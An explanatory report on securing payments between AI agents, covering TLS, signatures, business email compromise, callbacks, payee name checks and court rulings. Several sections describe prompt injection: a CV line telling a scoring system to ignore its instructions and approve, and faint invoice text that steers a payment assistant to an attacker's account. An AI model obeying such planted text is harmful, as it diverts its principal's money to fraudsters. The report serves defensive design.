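# Channel integrity and out-of-band checks between AI agents

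## How a channel between two agents can fail

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that follows instructions and chooses actions, such as looking things up or calling other software, to reach a goal. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to decide and act with limited human supervision. People and firms now use them to buy, pay and negotiate. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for, and the counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side of the deal. The two sides exchange messages over a channel, such as an email thread, a phone line or an encrypted connection. The channel's endpoints are the accounts, machines or agents that send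 and receive those messages.

A channel has integrity when the party at the far end is who it appears to be and its messages arrive unaltered. An agent that makes a payment in response to a message depends on both, and also on the sender's right to request the payment. When any of this is in doubt, the principal or the agent can make an out-of-band check, which confirms the message through a second channel outside the control of whoever controls the first.

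### What encryption, signatures and tokens establish

Agents commonly connect through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol web browsers use. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, lists three properties that a connection should keep even if an attacker controls the whole network: the machine that opens the connection (the client) can verify the machine it reaches (the server), only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody can alter the data undetected. The machines start with a handshake, in which they exchange values and derive the same secret keys from them. The server then sends a certificate and signs the whole handshake with a private key that only it should hold. The client proves its identity only if the server requests it, which many servers never do.

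A certificate ties a name, such as a web domain, to a public key. It is issued by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities. The client accepts the authority's own key without further proof, which makes that key a trust anchor. Developers who build on TLS must decide how their software interprets certificates. If an agent's software never checks that the name on the certificate matches the supplier's name, the agent can have a well-encrypted connection to an impostor.

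Digital signatures use the same pairing of keys on a single message. The sender signs with the private key and anyone can verify with the public one. TLS protection stops where the connection ends, so a marketplace or mail server between two agents can read and rewrite what passes through. A signature stays with the message all the way to the recipient. According to NIST's *Glossary*, however, a signature does not provide confidentiality or protection against replay, so an old signed message still verifies when an attacker sends it again.

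An access token is a pass that a service gives a program after login, so that the program doesn't have to log in again for every request. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* specifies a type of sender-constrained token, which works only for a program that can also prove it holds a particular private key. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

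These mechanisms all serve authentication, which is meant to establish who is speaking. NIST defines it as a process in which someone proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password, key or phone, that belongs to an account. This proof does not show who is using the authenticator. Authorisation is the separate decision about what that party may do. A supplier's sales agent can present valid credentials, quote prices and confirm delivery dates, and still have no right to change the account that customers pay into.

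For agents, the second matter is much less settled than the first. Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's approval. They also leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's initial work, although a payment between two firms' agents can easily involve one. NIST staff have since published more posts on agent identity, including Fisher (2026), *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

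### How an agent reads a message

Conventional payment software takes an account number from a fixed field. A language model receives its owner's instructions, the conversation so far and any new document or message as one continuous text, and predicts what text should follow. Some of the text it produces triggers actions, such as a payment.

A language model cannot reliably separate instructions from information in the text it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow that instruction. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

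Older technologies had the same weakness, and engineers removed it. Telephone switches once received control signals over the same line as voices. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a 1980s redesign moved the signals to a separate channel, so callers could no longer control the switch by whistling into the phone. Database programmers can likewise separate user input from commands. David C doubts that language models will ever get as complete a fix and advises designers to limit what a misled agent can do.

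### One payment, four frauds

Suppose a buyer's agent owes a supplier £48,000 and has dealt with the supplier's agent for months. Shortly before the payment is due, a message with new bank details arrives in the usual channel, apparently from the supplier's agent. Criminals have long used this trick on human payment clerks by email.

Authority is missing in every version of the fraud, because the supplier has not changed banks and nobody entitled to redirect the money has done so. Identity or message integrity fails only in some versions, and a technical check of the channel can raise an alarm only in those versions.

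| Fraud | What the buyer's agent sees | Identity | Message integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | A new connection under the supplier's name | Fails | Holds: the text is what the impostor wrote |
| Man in the middle | The supplier's real messages, with the bank details altered | Fails: the connection ends at the attacker | Fails |
| Endpoint takeover | A message from the supplier's real account | The check passes, but the attacker holds the credentials | Holds |
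| Steered agent | The supplier's real invoice, with an outsider's text in it | Holds | Holds |

**Impersonation.** An attacker connects to the buyer's agent and claims to be the supplier. If the buyer runs the server, TLS proves the buyer's identity to the caller, but it doesn't prove the caller's identity to the buyer unless the server demands a certificate. Agents often accept a familiar name, a plausible tone and perhaps an invoice number from a leaked email instead. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes systems in which agents recognise each other by conversational context and role descriptions, both of which an attacker can fake. A good defence is for the buyer to require a signature made with the key that the supplier registered months ago, which an impostor cannot produce. Asking about the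 last order might also work.

**Man in the middle.** Asking about the last order does not help against an attacker who keeps separate connections to the buyer's agent and the supplier's and passes messages between them. The real supplier answers everything correctly, and the attacker forwards the answers, changing only the account number. If the buyer's agent asks in the same channel whether the new details are right, the attacker can withhold the question from the supplier and write the reply.

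An attacker can sit between two agents even when its connections to both are properly encrypted. To get there, the attacker has to make at least one agent accept the wrong endpoint, for example by planting a false address where the agent looks up its supplier, or by obtaining a false certificate. Attackers obtained false certificates in 2011 after breaching the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) rates the danger highest where the connection has no authentication.

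Besides altering messages between legitimate agents, an attacker can replay, suppress or selectively deliver them (*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, 2026). In the £48,000 case, suppressing the supplier's reminders would give the attacker days to move the money. If the supplier signs its bank details, any change to them breaks the signature, but the buyer can rely on this only if it got the supplier's public key by some route other than the attacker's relay.

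In an **endpoint takeover**, the attacker has the supplier's password, key or bearer token, or has broken into the machine that runs its agent. The certificate is right and any signature verifies. The attacker can also read the earlier correspondence and refer to it. A sender-constrained token would stop someone who stole only the token, but not someone who controls the machine where the private key is stored. The only thing left for the buyer's agent to notice is that the account in the message differs from the one on file.

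**Steered agent.** In this version, the supplier's own agent sends the supplier's invoice over the right connection, but an outsider has filled in the invoice's free-text note. The outsider could do this through an order form if the supplier's system copies the form's comments onto its bills. The note gives a new account for payment, in type too faint for a person to see. *A2AS* (2025) describes a very similar attack, in which hidden text in an invoice causes a firm's assistant to replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's, and points out that employees cannot check every invoice at scale.

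The attacker needs very little access. *GreyZone* (2026) tests a banking assistant that retrieves a registered invoice, reads the vendor and the total, and prepares the payment. The attacker controls only the note on one invoice and gets back only an acknowledgement. The attacker tries to divert the payment to an outsider, although the policy under test forbids the assistant to treat invoice text as permission to change the payee. The assistant's instructions also required it to ask the user for confirmation before submitting, and it did. This confirmation does little to protect a user who checks the amount, which is correct, but not the payee.

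Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), an ordinary-looking invoice with the attacker's request added to it misled even Claude Opus 4.7, which often resisted more elaborate attempts. Signatures do not prevent this, because the injected text influences the agent's decision before anyone signs it, as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) shows for agent payments. Text planted in the supplier's incoming mail might also lead the supplier's agent to send the wrong bank details, and the buyer's agent would then receive an authentic message with false content.

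David C passes on a simple design rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading an invoice note could then do only what the note's writer is allowed to do, so a comment that an outsider typed into an order form could not determine where £48,000 goes.

### What an out-of-band check must satisfy

The formal model for out-of-band checks comes from a guideline on how people log in to accounts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user possesses and controls, that is "uniquely addressable", and that communicates securely with the verifier over an independent, secondary channel. The verifier is the system that checks the user's identity. It generates a short-lived secret, typically a six-digit code, and the user transfers the code from one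 channel to the other. This ties the login on the first channel to the person who holds the device. The code works once, and the login must finish within ten minutes.

A payment check uses this structure too, but it must establish both who the buyer is communicating with and whether this account should receive this sum. It has to meet four conditions.

The second channel must be independent of the first. NIST forbids email for out-of-band authentication because a password alone may open the mailbox and attackers may intercept or reroute the mail. A buyer who receives new bank details by email and confirms them by email has used one channel twice. NIST does allow both channels to end on the same device if the device leaks nothing from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent that handles both the supplier's messages and the confirmation will struggle to meet that condition,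 since the text from both channels can end up together in the model's input.

The buyer must also have known the second channel's address before the request came. A phone number in the message that announces the new account reaches whoever wrote the message. The usual check is therefore a callback to a number already on file. A recent change to that number deserves as much suspicion as a change of account. NIST treats setting or changing a registered number as enrolling a new authenticator, and advises verifiers to consider warning signs such as a SIM change before they rely on the phone network.

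An out-of-band check must repeat the details of the transaction. A returned code shows who holds the phone, and it would be just as valid if the account number were wrong. NIST also classes out-of-band authentication as not phishing-resistant, because a user can be tricked into giving the code to an impostor. Its guideline no longer accepts a method in which users compared two codes and pressed approve, because people approved without comparing, sometimes just to stop a stream of requests. This suggests that a buyer should ask a supplier to state the account number and the amount due, instead of reading them out and waiting for a yes.

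Finally, whoever answers must have the authority to refuse, and a refusal must stop the payment. A receptionist or customer-service agent replying from records the attacker has altered can only repeat those records. No reply must also count as a refusal, just as an unfinished login expires after ten minutes.

A callback made on these terms exposes both the impostor and the relay, because it reaches a supplier who knows nothing about a new account. Endpoint takeover is harder to catch, because if one agent answers both the supplier's messages and its phone, an attacker who controls that agent will confirm the fraud. With a steered agent, the call may never be made, because the hidden note can include a false claim that the supplier's finance team has already confirmed the change. Payment software outside the model should therefore trigger the check and hold any payment to a new account until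 the supplier's answer is on record.

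## Business email compromise and the callback rule

When criminals deceive a human clerk into redirecting a supplier's payment, police and banks call the crime business email compromise (BEC). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), also includes in its definition fraud against private individuals and fraud carried out through phone numbers and virtual meeting applications. Clerks' main defence against BEC is the callback.

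### From research to payout

*Urgent money transfer* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that fraudsters prepare by studying LinkedIn, company websites and the commercial register. They work out who can make payments, who gives that person instructions and who is away. Someone posing as a supplier also needs to know how much the buyer owes and when it is due, and can find both in a stolen mailbox.

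The fraudster then needs an address to write from. The cheap way is to register a lookalike domain, which differs from the supplier's by a character or two ("rn" in place of "m", for example), and copy the supplier's name and signature. The fraudster can also break into the supplier's real mailbox, for instance with a stolen password. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate treasury staff, collects such cases in its yearly survey. AFP (2026) quotes a respondent who said a scammer had taken over a key vendor's mailbox. The scammer's fake invoices passed every normal approval step, and staff entered the new bank details before the treasury department could confirm them. In the same survey, 39% of organisations reported receiving genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted.

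A fraudster posing as a supplier may simply send a new account number and a plausible reason for the change. One posing as a chief executive relies on rank and urgency. The NCSC describes requests for an urgent payment abroad, often followed by a question about the account balance, and flattering appeals to the employee's discretion. Some fraudsters also pose as a lawyer from a real Swiss law firm. Staff know how their boss writes but not how the lawyer does, so the imitation doesn't have to be good. An agent is in much the same position with a new counterparty, whose writing style it doesn't know.

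The victim's own staff then send the money. The bank receives a valid instruction from a real customer and has little reason to refuse it, although some banks now compare the payee's name with the name on the account. In AFP's survey, 49% of respondents said email fraudsters used wire transfers, down from 63% the year before.

The account that receives stolen money may belong to another victim. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri, about to close on a property, followed emailed instructions that seemed to come from the title company and wired over $1.3 million. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which works with banks to freeze stolen money, had the receiving account frozen. It then learned that the account's owner had fallen for a separate scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account.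 Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank whether the instructions were valid, and the sending bank issued a recall. The Oregon payment was caught by luck, because the fraudsters reused an account that had already been frozen.

### What email sender checks stop

The original email system did not check the sender, so anyone could write any address in the From line. Three later standards let a receiving mail server check which domain a message came from.

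With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the machine that delivered the message is on it. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature, and the domain's owner publishes the key for verifying it. The domain that these checks verify need not be the one the reader sees, so a fraudster can pass both for their own domain and still show the supplier's address in the From line.

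DMARC closes that gap. The IETF published the current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, in May 2026. According to the email authentication vendor Suped, a message passes if SPF or DKIM passes and the domain that passed matches the domain in the From line. The domain's owner can ask receivers to reject failing mail, quarantine it, or do nothing, but the receiving server makes the final decision.

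| What the fraudster does | Result of the sender checks |
|---|---|
| Writes the supplier's exact address in the From line and sends from an unrelated server | Fail, and the receiver may block the message |
| Registers a lookalike domain and sets up its records properly | Pass, for the lookalike domain |
| Shows the supplier's name beside an unrelated address | Pass, for the unrelated domain |
| Logs in to the supplier's real mailbox | Pass, for the supplier's domain |

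The IETF lists false display names among the security considerations for DMARC. Many mail programs show the name more prominently than the address, so a reader may never look at the domain.

Email sent from a supplier's stolen mailbox passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The fraudster's message leaves through the supplier's own mail server, which is on the SPF list and adds a valid DKIM signature, and it comes from the right domain. The three standards verify domains and servers but can't establish who typed the message. Marking outside messages as external, as the NCSC recommends, can expose an outsider who poses as the chief executive. It doesn't help with a supplier, whose genuine mail is external too.

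A program that compares the sender's domain with the one on file, character by character, will catch every "rn" that should be an "m", which a clerk can miss. The comparison finds no difference if an attacker is using the genuine mailbox.

### What the loss figures can show

The FBI's figures for BEC over three years are as follows. The last row divides losses by complaints.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
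|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Mean loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

BEC accounted for about 2.5% of complaints to IC3 in 2025 but nearly 15% of the losses, and only investment fraud cost victims more. Total BEC losses rose by a tenth in a year because there were more complaints, while the mean loss per complaint fell.

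Only 135 of these complaints, with losses of about $30 million, mentioned AI. The FBI applies its AI label to complaints that refer to AI, so the count leaves out victims who never suspected that software wrote the email or produced the voice. The FBI makes the same point about investment scams. The $30 million is therefore a poor guide to how often BEC gangs use AI.

Recovery depends heavily on speed. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the Recovery Asset Team sends the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has already moved, the team can pursue it to a second account. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%.

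That rate covers all fraud, and the FBI does not give a separate rate for BEC. Most of the cases used to be BEC, but in 2025 technical support scams and account takeovers took a larger share. The 3,900 cases were less than 1% of the roughly 453,000 complaints of online fraud that year, and presumably included many that victims reported quickly and with full bank details. A BEC victim should not expect to get 58% back, and frozen money still has to be returned to the victim.

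Among the organisations in AFP's survey that experienced payments fraud, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of the lost money and 20% recovered none. Almost half of those with annual revenue under $1 billion recovered less than a tenth. These figures, too, cover every kind of payments fraud, including forged cheques.

AFP reports that BEC affected 74% of organisations in 2025, a significant increase on both 2023 and 2024. The figure includes failed attempts, so a firm that deleted one false invoice counts the same as a firm that lost millions. It is also unclear which organisations the figure covers. AFP presents it as a share of all organisations, but a chart with nearly the same number covers only the 76% of the sample that experienced payments fraud. If the 74% applies only to that group, the share of all organisations would be about 56%.

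Both sets of figures come from people who chose to report. The FBI's total is a reasonable minimum for the money victims say they lost, and it can be used to rank crimes roughly. It doesn't show how common the fraud is, because an unknown number of victims never report (CyberScoop, *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, 2026). A rise in complaints may reflect more fraud, more reporting or both. Some people file twice, and FBI analysts assign each complaint a single crime type and can later revise the loss.

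AFP's survey has a different bias. It covers 465 treasury practitioners among AFP's members and prospects, 59% of whom work for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, so it is better evidence about large American companies than about small firms where the owner pays the bills. The NCSC's count also comes from reports. It received 971 reports of CEO fraud last year, up from 719, and warns in its bulletin of attacks on small firms and associations.

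### The rule and the reasons for it

Firms that follow the rule call back before paying any new or changed account. AFP adds that the call should go to an authorised contact. The NCSC gives the same advice for urgent requests that appear to come from a superior.

The callback rule works partly because a criminal who has stolen a mailbox usually doesn't control the phone line too. To receive the call, they would have to take over the line, for instance by persuading the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card. IC3 received 971 complaints of such SIM swaps in 2025, against 24,768 of BEC. This comparison somewhat understates how often phone lines are compromised, because each complaint has only one crime type and a SIM swap used in a BEC fraud could be counted under BEC.

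It also matters who places the call. A caller can fake the number on the recipient's screen but can't as easily redirect calls made to that number. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes a case in which a fraudster posing as a firm's banking partner used the bank's legitimate phone number. Staff found the request credible enough to escalate, and only a separate check with the bank exposed the fraud.

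The NCSC also recommends that two people approve every payment and every change to a supplier's account number, with no exceptions for senior management. This protects well against a single employee under pressure, but less well when both approvers look at the same forged papers, as probably happened with the stolen vendor mailbox. A callback helps in that situation because it brings in evidence from outside the email thread.

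Neither AFP nor the FBI measures how much money callbacks save. AFP asked its respondents to rate how effective the controls were. Of the organisations surveyed, 94% had the callback rule, and 63% rated it very effective, the highest share for any of the eight controls on AFP's list. Another 31% called it effective and 6% somewhat effective.

These are the opinions of people who work with the rule, and they can't be turned into a sum of money. Few firms lack a callback rule, so it is hard to compare firms with and without one. Having a rule also doesn't mean that staff phone every time. AFP lists a bank service that checks cheques against a list, notifications from vendors, and alerts from banks among the most common triggers for detecting fraud. A vendor's notification may well come when the vendor asks where its money is.

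A better measurement would cover every request to change bank details, record whether someone called and what the payee answered, and compare losses with and without a call. Firms that route such requests through software could keep that record with little extra work.

### How callbacks fail

Staff often don't make the callback. In several of the incidents AFP collected, they bypassed it or confirmed the change by email, sometimes in the same thread as the request. In one case, an organisation made three payments totalling $150,000 after a routine-looking request from a trusted vendor before anyone noticed the problem, and it recovered only $915. AFP doesn't record whether anyone phoned the vendor.

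Skipping the callback is understandable. Most changes of bank details are presumably genuine, so a clerk who calls every time will almost always hear that everything is fine. The call also takes time, the contact may be out, and the supplier wants to be paid.

A callback can also fail because the clerk calls a number the criminal supplied. Another of AFP's respondents described someone who posed as a client and emailed new bank details to the sales and accounts payable teams. Accounts payable called the number in the email, and the person who answered confirmed the change. Two accidents kept the firm from losing money. Its system failed to update the details properly, so the first payment went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the firm sent a wire, which came back because the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires. Nobody at the firm spoke to the real client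 until after the wire came back.

This failure is worse than a skipped call in one respect, because the file now shows a completed callback and anyone who reviews the payment later has a reason to trust it.

Voice cloning exploits people's trust in a familiar voice. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* summarises a case that the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported in January 2026. An entrepreneur from the canton of Schwyz lost several million francs after fraudsters phoned repeatedly over two weeks, using audio manipulated to sound like a trusted business partner. The victim sent several transfers to a bank account in Asia before the deception came to light. Neither Biometric Update nor the NCSC, which also describes the case, mentions a callback, though there was plenty of time for one.

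The best-known video case is that of Arup, a British engineering firm. *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong Government's June 2024 reply to a legislator, gives the police account without naming the firm. In January 2024 an employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the UK head office, inviting the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police believe that the fraudsters generated the meeting from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. The fraudsters had recorded it in advance, so there was no real interaction. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message.

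Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had set aside some early suspicions and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). The employee discovered the fraud by checking with the UK head office, and the company began investigating a week after the first contact. The check was effectively a callback, but it came after the money had left. The earlier video meeting had seemed to provide the same reassurance, although the fraudsters had proposed it and controlled everything on the screen.

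Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum interview *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). Nobody broke into Arup's computers. Out of curiosity, Greig tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing.

Hong Kong police suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head, or testing them with questions about the conversation. A question might have exposed the recorded Arup meeting. But such tests are getting weaker. Aurigin.ai, which sells deepfake detection, argues that head movements and challenge questions now fail against AI-generated faces and voices. Biometric Update cites research from Queen Mary University of London in which average listeners could no longer tell cloned voices from real ones.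 The police also advise confirming any request for money with a phone call, which is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a fake by sight or sound.

A cloned voice helps a fraudster who calls the buyer, but not when the buyer dials the old number and reaches the real partner. However, a clerk who dials the wrong number can no longer count on noticing that the voice is wrong. AFP also describes a deepfake video call in which a false chief financial officer asked for an urgent payment over WhatsApp. AFP credits the firm's "stop, think and ask" policy, which required further validation, with stopping the fraud.

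Only 7% of organisations that experienced payments fraud in AFP's survey reported a deepfake attempt. The NCSC judged in January that manipulated video conferences were still too complex for widespread use and that attackers were concentrating on phone calls and cloned voices.

### What an agent could do on the call

Making a callback takes effort. The caller has to notice that the payment details have changed, find the right number and reach someone authorized to confirm the change, often when the request is marked urgent. They have to do this again for the next supplier, even when all of last month's calls turned out to be unnecessary.

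Software is well suited to much of this work. Once the payment system has put a payment on hold, an agent that can speak on the phone could call the number on file, ask for the named contact and check the account number they read out, digit by digit, against the one on the payment. It could make a hundred calls a day and record each one. Skipped calls, the most common failure in AFP's cases, would largely disappear if the agent could not lift the hold itself.

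A language model may make the same mistake as a clerk and call the phone number given in an email because it is there and looks right. The email can also say that the finance team has moved to a new line. The number should therefore come from the supplier record, through software that the model can't overrule, and the agent that reads incoming mail should not have permission to edit that record.

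The agent also has to be careful with what it hears, because the person at the other end can try to persuade it, as a fraudster would a clerk, and their words reach the model as text, just as an email does. The agent needs only an account number and a yes or no from the call. If the payment system accepts nothing else, a story about an exception has no effect on the payment.

Replacing employees with agents also removes a useful check, because people notice things that nobody thought to record. AFP reports a case in which an employee questioned an invoice because it mentioned an old company location and a person who had left, which led to the discovery of a wider fraud attempt. An agent could check an invoice against a list of staff and addresses, but only if somebody keeps the list up to date. People's suspicion isn't reliable, though, and the Arup employee went ahead despite having some.

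The harder problem may be at the supplier's end. AFP's survey respondents report that fraudsters also phone accounts payable departments and ask them to confirm transactions, so a supplier has good reason to hang up on an automated call asking for its bank details. It could then ring the buyer on a number from its own records, which makes the check mutual. Alternatively, the two firms could agree on a passcode in advance and never put it in an email. In the survey, 42% of organisations already use such passcodes for wire transfers. An agent can use a different passcode for each supplier, but the software that places the call should store them, because a well-written message might get the model to disclose a passcode in its input.

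## Payee name checks and who bears the loss

In a callback, the payer asks the supplier whether an account is the right one. The payer's bank can make a narrower check by asking the receiving bank whether the account belongs to the person or firm the payer named. Transfer systems have traditionally sent money by account number alone, so a payer who entered a supplier's name with a stranger's account number paid the stranger. British banks began checking names in 2020 under the Confirmation of Payee scheme. The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory in the euro area on 9 October 2025.

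### The request and the four answers

The payer enters a name and an account number. The payer's bank sends both to the receiving bank, which compares the name with its record of the account holder and returns an answer before the payer authorises the transfer. UK Finance's *Confirmation of Payee*, a guide from the British banking trade body, and Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) list nearly the same possible answers.

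| Answer | What the receiving bank found | What the payer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name agrees with the account holder's | Go ahead |
| Close match | The name is similar, and the payer sees the real one | Correct the name and try again, or ask the payee |
| No match | The name is wrong | Ask the payee, or go ahead regardless |
| Unavailable | Nothing, because no comparison took place | Confirm the details another way, or go ahead unchecked |

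According to the Payments Association, an industry body, "unavailable" can mean that the check timed out, that the account holder has opted out, or that the account does not exist.

A mismatch can also be innocent, because customers often know a business by its trade name while the bank has its registered name. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* advises a payer who gets a warning to ask the business that sent the invoice, not the bank. As with a callback, the payer should use contact details already on file.

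In Britain the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check, and later extended the duty to around 400 more firms. Its *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) counted over 320 organisations offering the check, more than 99% of those that initiate payments over Faster Payments, the country's near-instant transfer system. They ran over two million checks a day.

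In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the name check. The regulation is about instant transfers in euro, but Siebrecht and a colleague at PwC Legal point out that the check applies to all credit transfers. They add that payers who are not consumers may waive the check and opt back in later. A firm that lets an agent pay its bills has good reason not to waive it.

### Effects and gaps

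The strongest evidence concerns honest mistakes. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) used data from the six banking groups and found fewer accidentally misdirected payments of the kinds a name check can catch.

Its claims about fraud were weaker. It concluded that the check had probably prevented a larger rise in authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Losses to these scams were still £355 million in the first half of 2021, more than losses to card fraud. The pandemic had brought more scams of every sort, so nobody could directly observe what would have happened without the check. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022) cited "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of some types of scam, and that participating firms' accounts were receiving less stolen money.

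Part of that second effect was displacement. The regulator had found fraudsters moving to institutions that did not yet offer the check, so the fall in fraud at participating banks overstated the gain for the country. Near-universal coverage has since closed much of this route, although respondents to the 2021 consultation also mentioned fraudsters moving to money transfer services and cryptocurrency exchanges.

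Industry bodies and vendors tend to be more confident. The Payments Association calls the service crucial and says it significantly lowers the risk of certain frauds. The regulator's findings deserve more weight because it collected data from the banks, though it was also judging its own policy.

Where the check does operate, criminals can talk the victim past the warning, for instance by explaining in advance why the name will not match. Some respondents also blamed "click fatigue" and customers who could not tell one warning from another. However, the number and value of scams that went ahead after a "no match" kept falling in the data the regulator received after its first analysis.

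The other way to get past the check is to produce a match. Some fraudsters direct victims to an account held in a name that will pass the check by a mule, who passes the stolen money on. The victim then seems to have a bank's assurance that the payment is safe. This is easier than it sounds because the check uses the name the payer enters, which the fraudster may also have supplied. In one of the American cases below, the false instructions gave the account holder as "K.B. Key Logistics LLC" and claimed that this company traded under the real seller's name. A buyer who copied the company name into a name check would presumably have got a match.

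A third gap is that the check is not required everywhere. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Instant Payments Regulation update*, payment firms in EU countries outside the euro area need not offer it until 9 July 2027. American law does not require the receiving bank to compare the names, as the second of the two rulings below shows.

### What an agent should do with each answer

The name check is an out-of-band check because the receiving bank's reply reaches the agent outside its conversation with the supplier. A fraudster who controls the email thread cannot write that reply. The check takes much less effort than a phone call, but it confirms only who holds the account, not that the supplier wants to be paid there.

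The name in the request should come from the buyer's own supplier record. If a language model takes the name from a fraudulent invoice, the fraudster has chosen both the name and the account the bank checks it against.

A match on that basis is good evidence for an account the buyer has paid before. For a new account, the buyer still needs a callback, since a criminal can open or borrow an account in a suitable name. Unlike a careful clerk, an agent told to get the bill paid could respond to a "close match" by copying the returned name into the form and asking again, and the second answer would be a match. UK Finance's suggestion to correct the name and retry makes sense for a person who has misspelt it. An agent's payment software should allow a second attempt only with a name already on the supplier record and refer anything else to a person.

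A "no match" result should stop the payment until a callback resolves the mismatch. Agents have an advantage over people here because repeated warnings don't make software less likely to act on them. But a model can be fooled by the same stories that persuade human victims, so the bank's answer and the callback reply should both go straight to the payment software.

An "unavailable" result does not show whether the payee's name matches the account, so it should not count as a pass. On a new account it is a mild warning sign, because fraudsters have previously moved to institutions without the check.

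The model doesn't have to interpret any of this. Three of the four answers are fixed values, and the fourth adds only a name, which software can compare with the record.

### Two American rulings on diverted payments

When the checks fail or nobody makes them, the money is usually gone, and the courts have to decide which innocent party bears the loss. Two federal appeals courts have considered this question, the first in a dispute between buyer and seller and the second in a dispute between the payer and the receiving bank.

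In the Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer agreed to buy twenty Ford Explorers from another for $736,225. A hacker had access to the mailbox of the seller's sales manager and set up rules that sent the buyer's emails to the deleted items folder and copied them to a Gmail account. From there, the hacker could forward the harmless ones back to the manager. When the buyer offered a cheque, the hacker replied from the manager's genuine address that a wire transfer would be better "due to some tax related procedures". The buyer wired the money in three instalments, received a false confirmation after each, and collected the cars.

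The seller sued for payment, and the trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again simply because the seller had never received the money. The appeals court reversed. It applied contract law on shared mistakes and agency law, under which someone who carelessly lets an impostor appear to act for them may have to bear the loss. Under either approach, how careful each side had been mattered. The court sent the case back for a trial to decide who had been in the best position to prevent the fraud and how responsible each dealer was.

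The court drew on two earlier cases with opposite results. In one, a truck buyer bore a $570,000 loss because it did not check with the seller when new wiring instructions contradicted the old ones. In the other, a lawyer knew that someone had tried to divert his client's $63,000 settlement to a London account but did not warn the firm that was about to pay it, so the firm did not have to pay twice.

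This approach gives the seller a reason to secure its mailbox and pass on warnings, and the buyer a reason to question a change in how it pays. Questioning a change can take little effort. A third dealer received false wiring instructions from the hacked mailbox a few days later, became suspicious and contacted the seller, which exposed the fraud. However, neither side can know before a trial how a judge or jury will divide the loss. The opinion is also unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, and the court acknowledged that there was little authority on the subject.

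The Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) concerned Studco, a metal fabricator that had bought steel from the same supplier for over nine years. In October 2018 Studco received emails saying that the supplier had changed banks. The emails came from "Olysteel.net" instead of the supplier's domain, "Olysteel.com", and the new account was at a small credit union in Virginia, although the supplier was based in Ohio. Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 to the account, which belonged to Lesa Taylor, a customer of the credit union who thought she was handling money for estate agents. Studco then paid again, this time to the real supplier, and sued the credit union.

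The credit union's software compared names on incoming payments and recorded a warning that the supplier's name did not match Taylor's. But it produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, some for a missing initial, and nobody read them. The trial judge found this unreasonable and awarded Studco the full sum.

The appeals court reversed that decision too. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that American states have adopted for such transfers, lets the receiving bank rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. The judges took this to mean that an individual employee must actually know, not merely that the bank should have known. The loss stays with the person who dealt with the thief and supplied the wrong number.

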